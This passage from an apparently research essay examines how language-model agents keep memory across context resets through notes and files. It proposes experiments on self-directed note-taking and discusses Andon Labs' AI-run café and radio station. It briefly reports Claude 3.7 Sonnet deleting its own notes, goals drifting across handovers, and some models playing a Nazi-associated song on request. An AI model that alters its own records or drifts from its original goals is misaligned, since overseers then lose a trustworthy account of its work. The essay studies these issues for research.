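aₜ₊₁ = π(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ)

The record is always complete and correct, and no action can alter it. A language-model agent that works across resets is closer to

aₜ₊₁ = π(rₜ, m(wₜ))

Here rₜ is the recent text still in the agent's context, wₜ is the state of the world, and m(wₜ) is what the agent reads from notes and files in that world. The agent's actions change wₜ, so they can also change what it will later believe about its own past. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet deleted its notes on Mt. Moon, it changed what it would know the next time it entered the cave.

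Even an undamaged record can mislead an agent. Andon Labs lets AI models run a real café in Stockholm, and Petersson described how GPT-5.5 justified keeping the café's opening hours. The model found no past sales outside those hours, but the café had never been open at any other time. It overlooked how its own schedule had shaped the data. People make the same mistake, so weak statistical reasoning could explain it just as well as a poor self-model.

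Demski and Garrabrant also discuss robust delegation, the problem of creating a successor that will reliably pursue the same goals. They focus mainly on successors more capable than the agent that creates them. After a reset, an agent's successor normally has the same weights but less information. Delegating to it is easier in one way, because both agents have the same training and tend to read a sentence similarly. But the successor knows only what it can learn about the task from the notes and files, and it can't ask the earlier agent what a note meant.

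The successor can also be a different model. In the café, GPT-5.5 took over from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had lost money. GPT-5.5's results looked better, but Gemini had run the café during the unusual weeks after it opened, so the change was not a fair test of how well one model can take over from another.

This is arguably a practical obstacle that grows with the length of the task. An agent that works for months keeps its memory in many files, which it or others can overwrite. It has to evaluate these records using judgment that they have partly shaped. Its goals can shift slightly at each handover, and it may have no independent record of the original goals.

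Others would see these failures as an ordinary engineering problem. Databases, backups and version control have protected records for decades, and a harness can store the user's request and a complete log where the agent can't change them. Companies already cope with staff who leave and hand their work to strangers. The much steadier results on Vending-Bench 2 fit this view, since the tools improved along with the models, but nobody has measured how much the tools contributed.

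Engineering can probably solve most of the storage problem. It has helped less with deciding what to read back, because an agent that doesn't know what it is missing can make little use of a complete log of several million tokens. It also can't guarantee that a successor will interpret an instruction as the user intended, even if the harness preserves every word.

### Experiments that could settle more

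The most direct experiment would give many copies of an agent the same half-finished task and tell only some of them that the harness is about to clear their context. All of the copies could then write notes. Half of the important facts would exist only in the context, and the rest would also be in the project's files.

Suppose agents that aren't warned of a reset record 30% of the facts that will disappear and 30% of those they can look up again. If the warning raises both figures to 60%, it has made the agents write more, which any instruction about notes might do. If warned agents instead record 80% of the facts that will disappear and 35% of the others, they have taken their later situation into account. Researchers could also give some agents a false warning, to separate the effect of the warning from that of the reset.

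Nobody seems to have reported this exact experiment. The test with GPT-4o mini's three memory sizes comes closest, but it measured only how often the model used its note tools. Without detailed guidance, the agents in *Continual-ARC* wrote notes that saved them little or nothing, even though they knew that puzzles would return. Because every agent knew this, the study can't show whether knowing it changed their notes.

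Researchers could also have two models write for themselves and for each other. Let Y(w, r) be the success rate when model w writes the summary and model r continues from it. The advantage of writing for oneself is

S = ½ [Y(A, A) + Y(B, B)] − ½ [Y(A, B) + Y(B, A)]

If one model writes better summaries overall or is better at the task, that difference cancels out. A positive S would mean that models write in a way that suits themselves in particular.

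Chen's experiment on forgotten rules happens to contain the necessary combinations, because GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek each continued from both models' summaries. With Y as the percentage of sessions in which the agent obeyed the company rule,

S = ½ (100 + 7) − ½ (87 + 47) = −13.5 percentage points

These results show no sign that either model wrote especially well for itself, and GLM-5.1's better summaries explain most of the pattern. But the comparison covers only five tasks, and GLM-5.1 had a perfect record with its own summaries, so a larger advantage could not have shown up. Li, Hou and colleagues also found that GLM-4.7-Flash solved more coding tasks with Qwen3.5-27B's summaries than with its own, but they did not test Qwen3.5-27B with GLM-4.7-Flash's summaries.

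A positive S might come from shared vocabulary or similar training rather than from a self-model. To check this, researchers could keep the same reader and change only what they tell the writer about it. An agent that uses its self-model should write differently when told the reader is "yourself, without this conversation" than when told it is a smaller model that needs more explanation.

In Andon Labs' interview with Latent Space, Backlund said that models are very bad at knowing which tools they need. When asked to build an inventory system for their own use, they tend to make it far too complicated and fail to improve it as they work. Petersson added that models seem better at writing tools for other people. One of the interviewers disagreed in part, saying that models can adjust an existing set of tools to suit themselves. None of them gave figures.

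In another test, researchers would ask an agent, just before a reset, to predict which of 20 questions about the task it will be able to answer afterwards. A fresh copy would then try to answer them from the agent's notes. A different model, given the same information as the agent, would also predict which questions the copy could answer. If its predictions were just as accurate, the agent's predictions would show careful reading but no special knowledge of itself.

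Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues ran a related test without resets in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. On simple tasks only, each model predicted its own answers better than a second model did after training on the same record of the first model's behavior. This result is some evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outside observer lacks, but predicting a short answer is much easier than predicting what it will need after a week's work.

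All these experiments need many continuations of the same long task, which is expensive if every run has to start from the beginning. Petersson described how Andon Labs avoids this by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's accumulated history, and continuing each copy in simulation. After a listener asked an AI-run radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches, Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in none. Researchers could copy an agent's work in the same way just before a reset and warn half of the copies.
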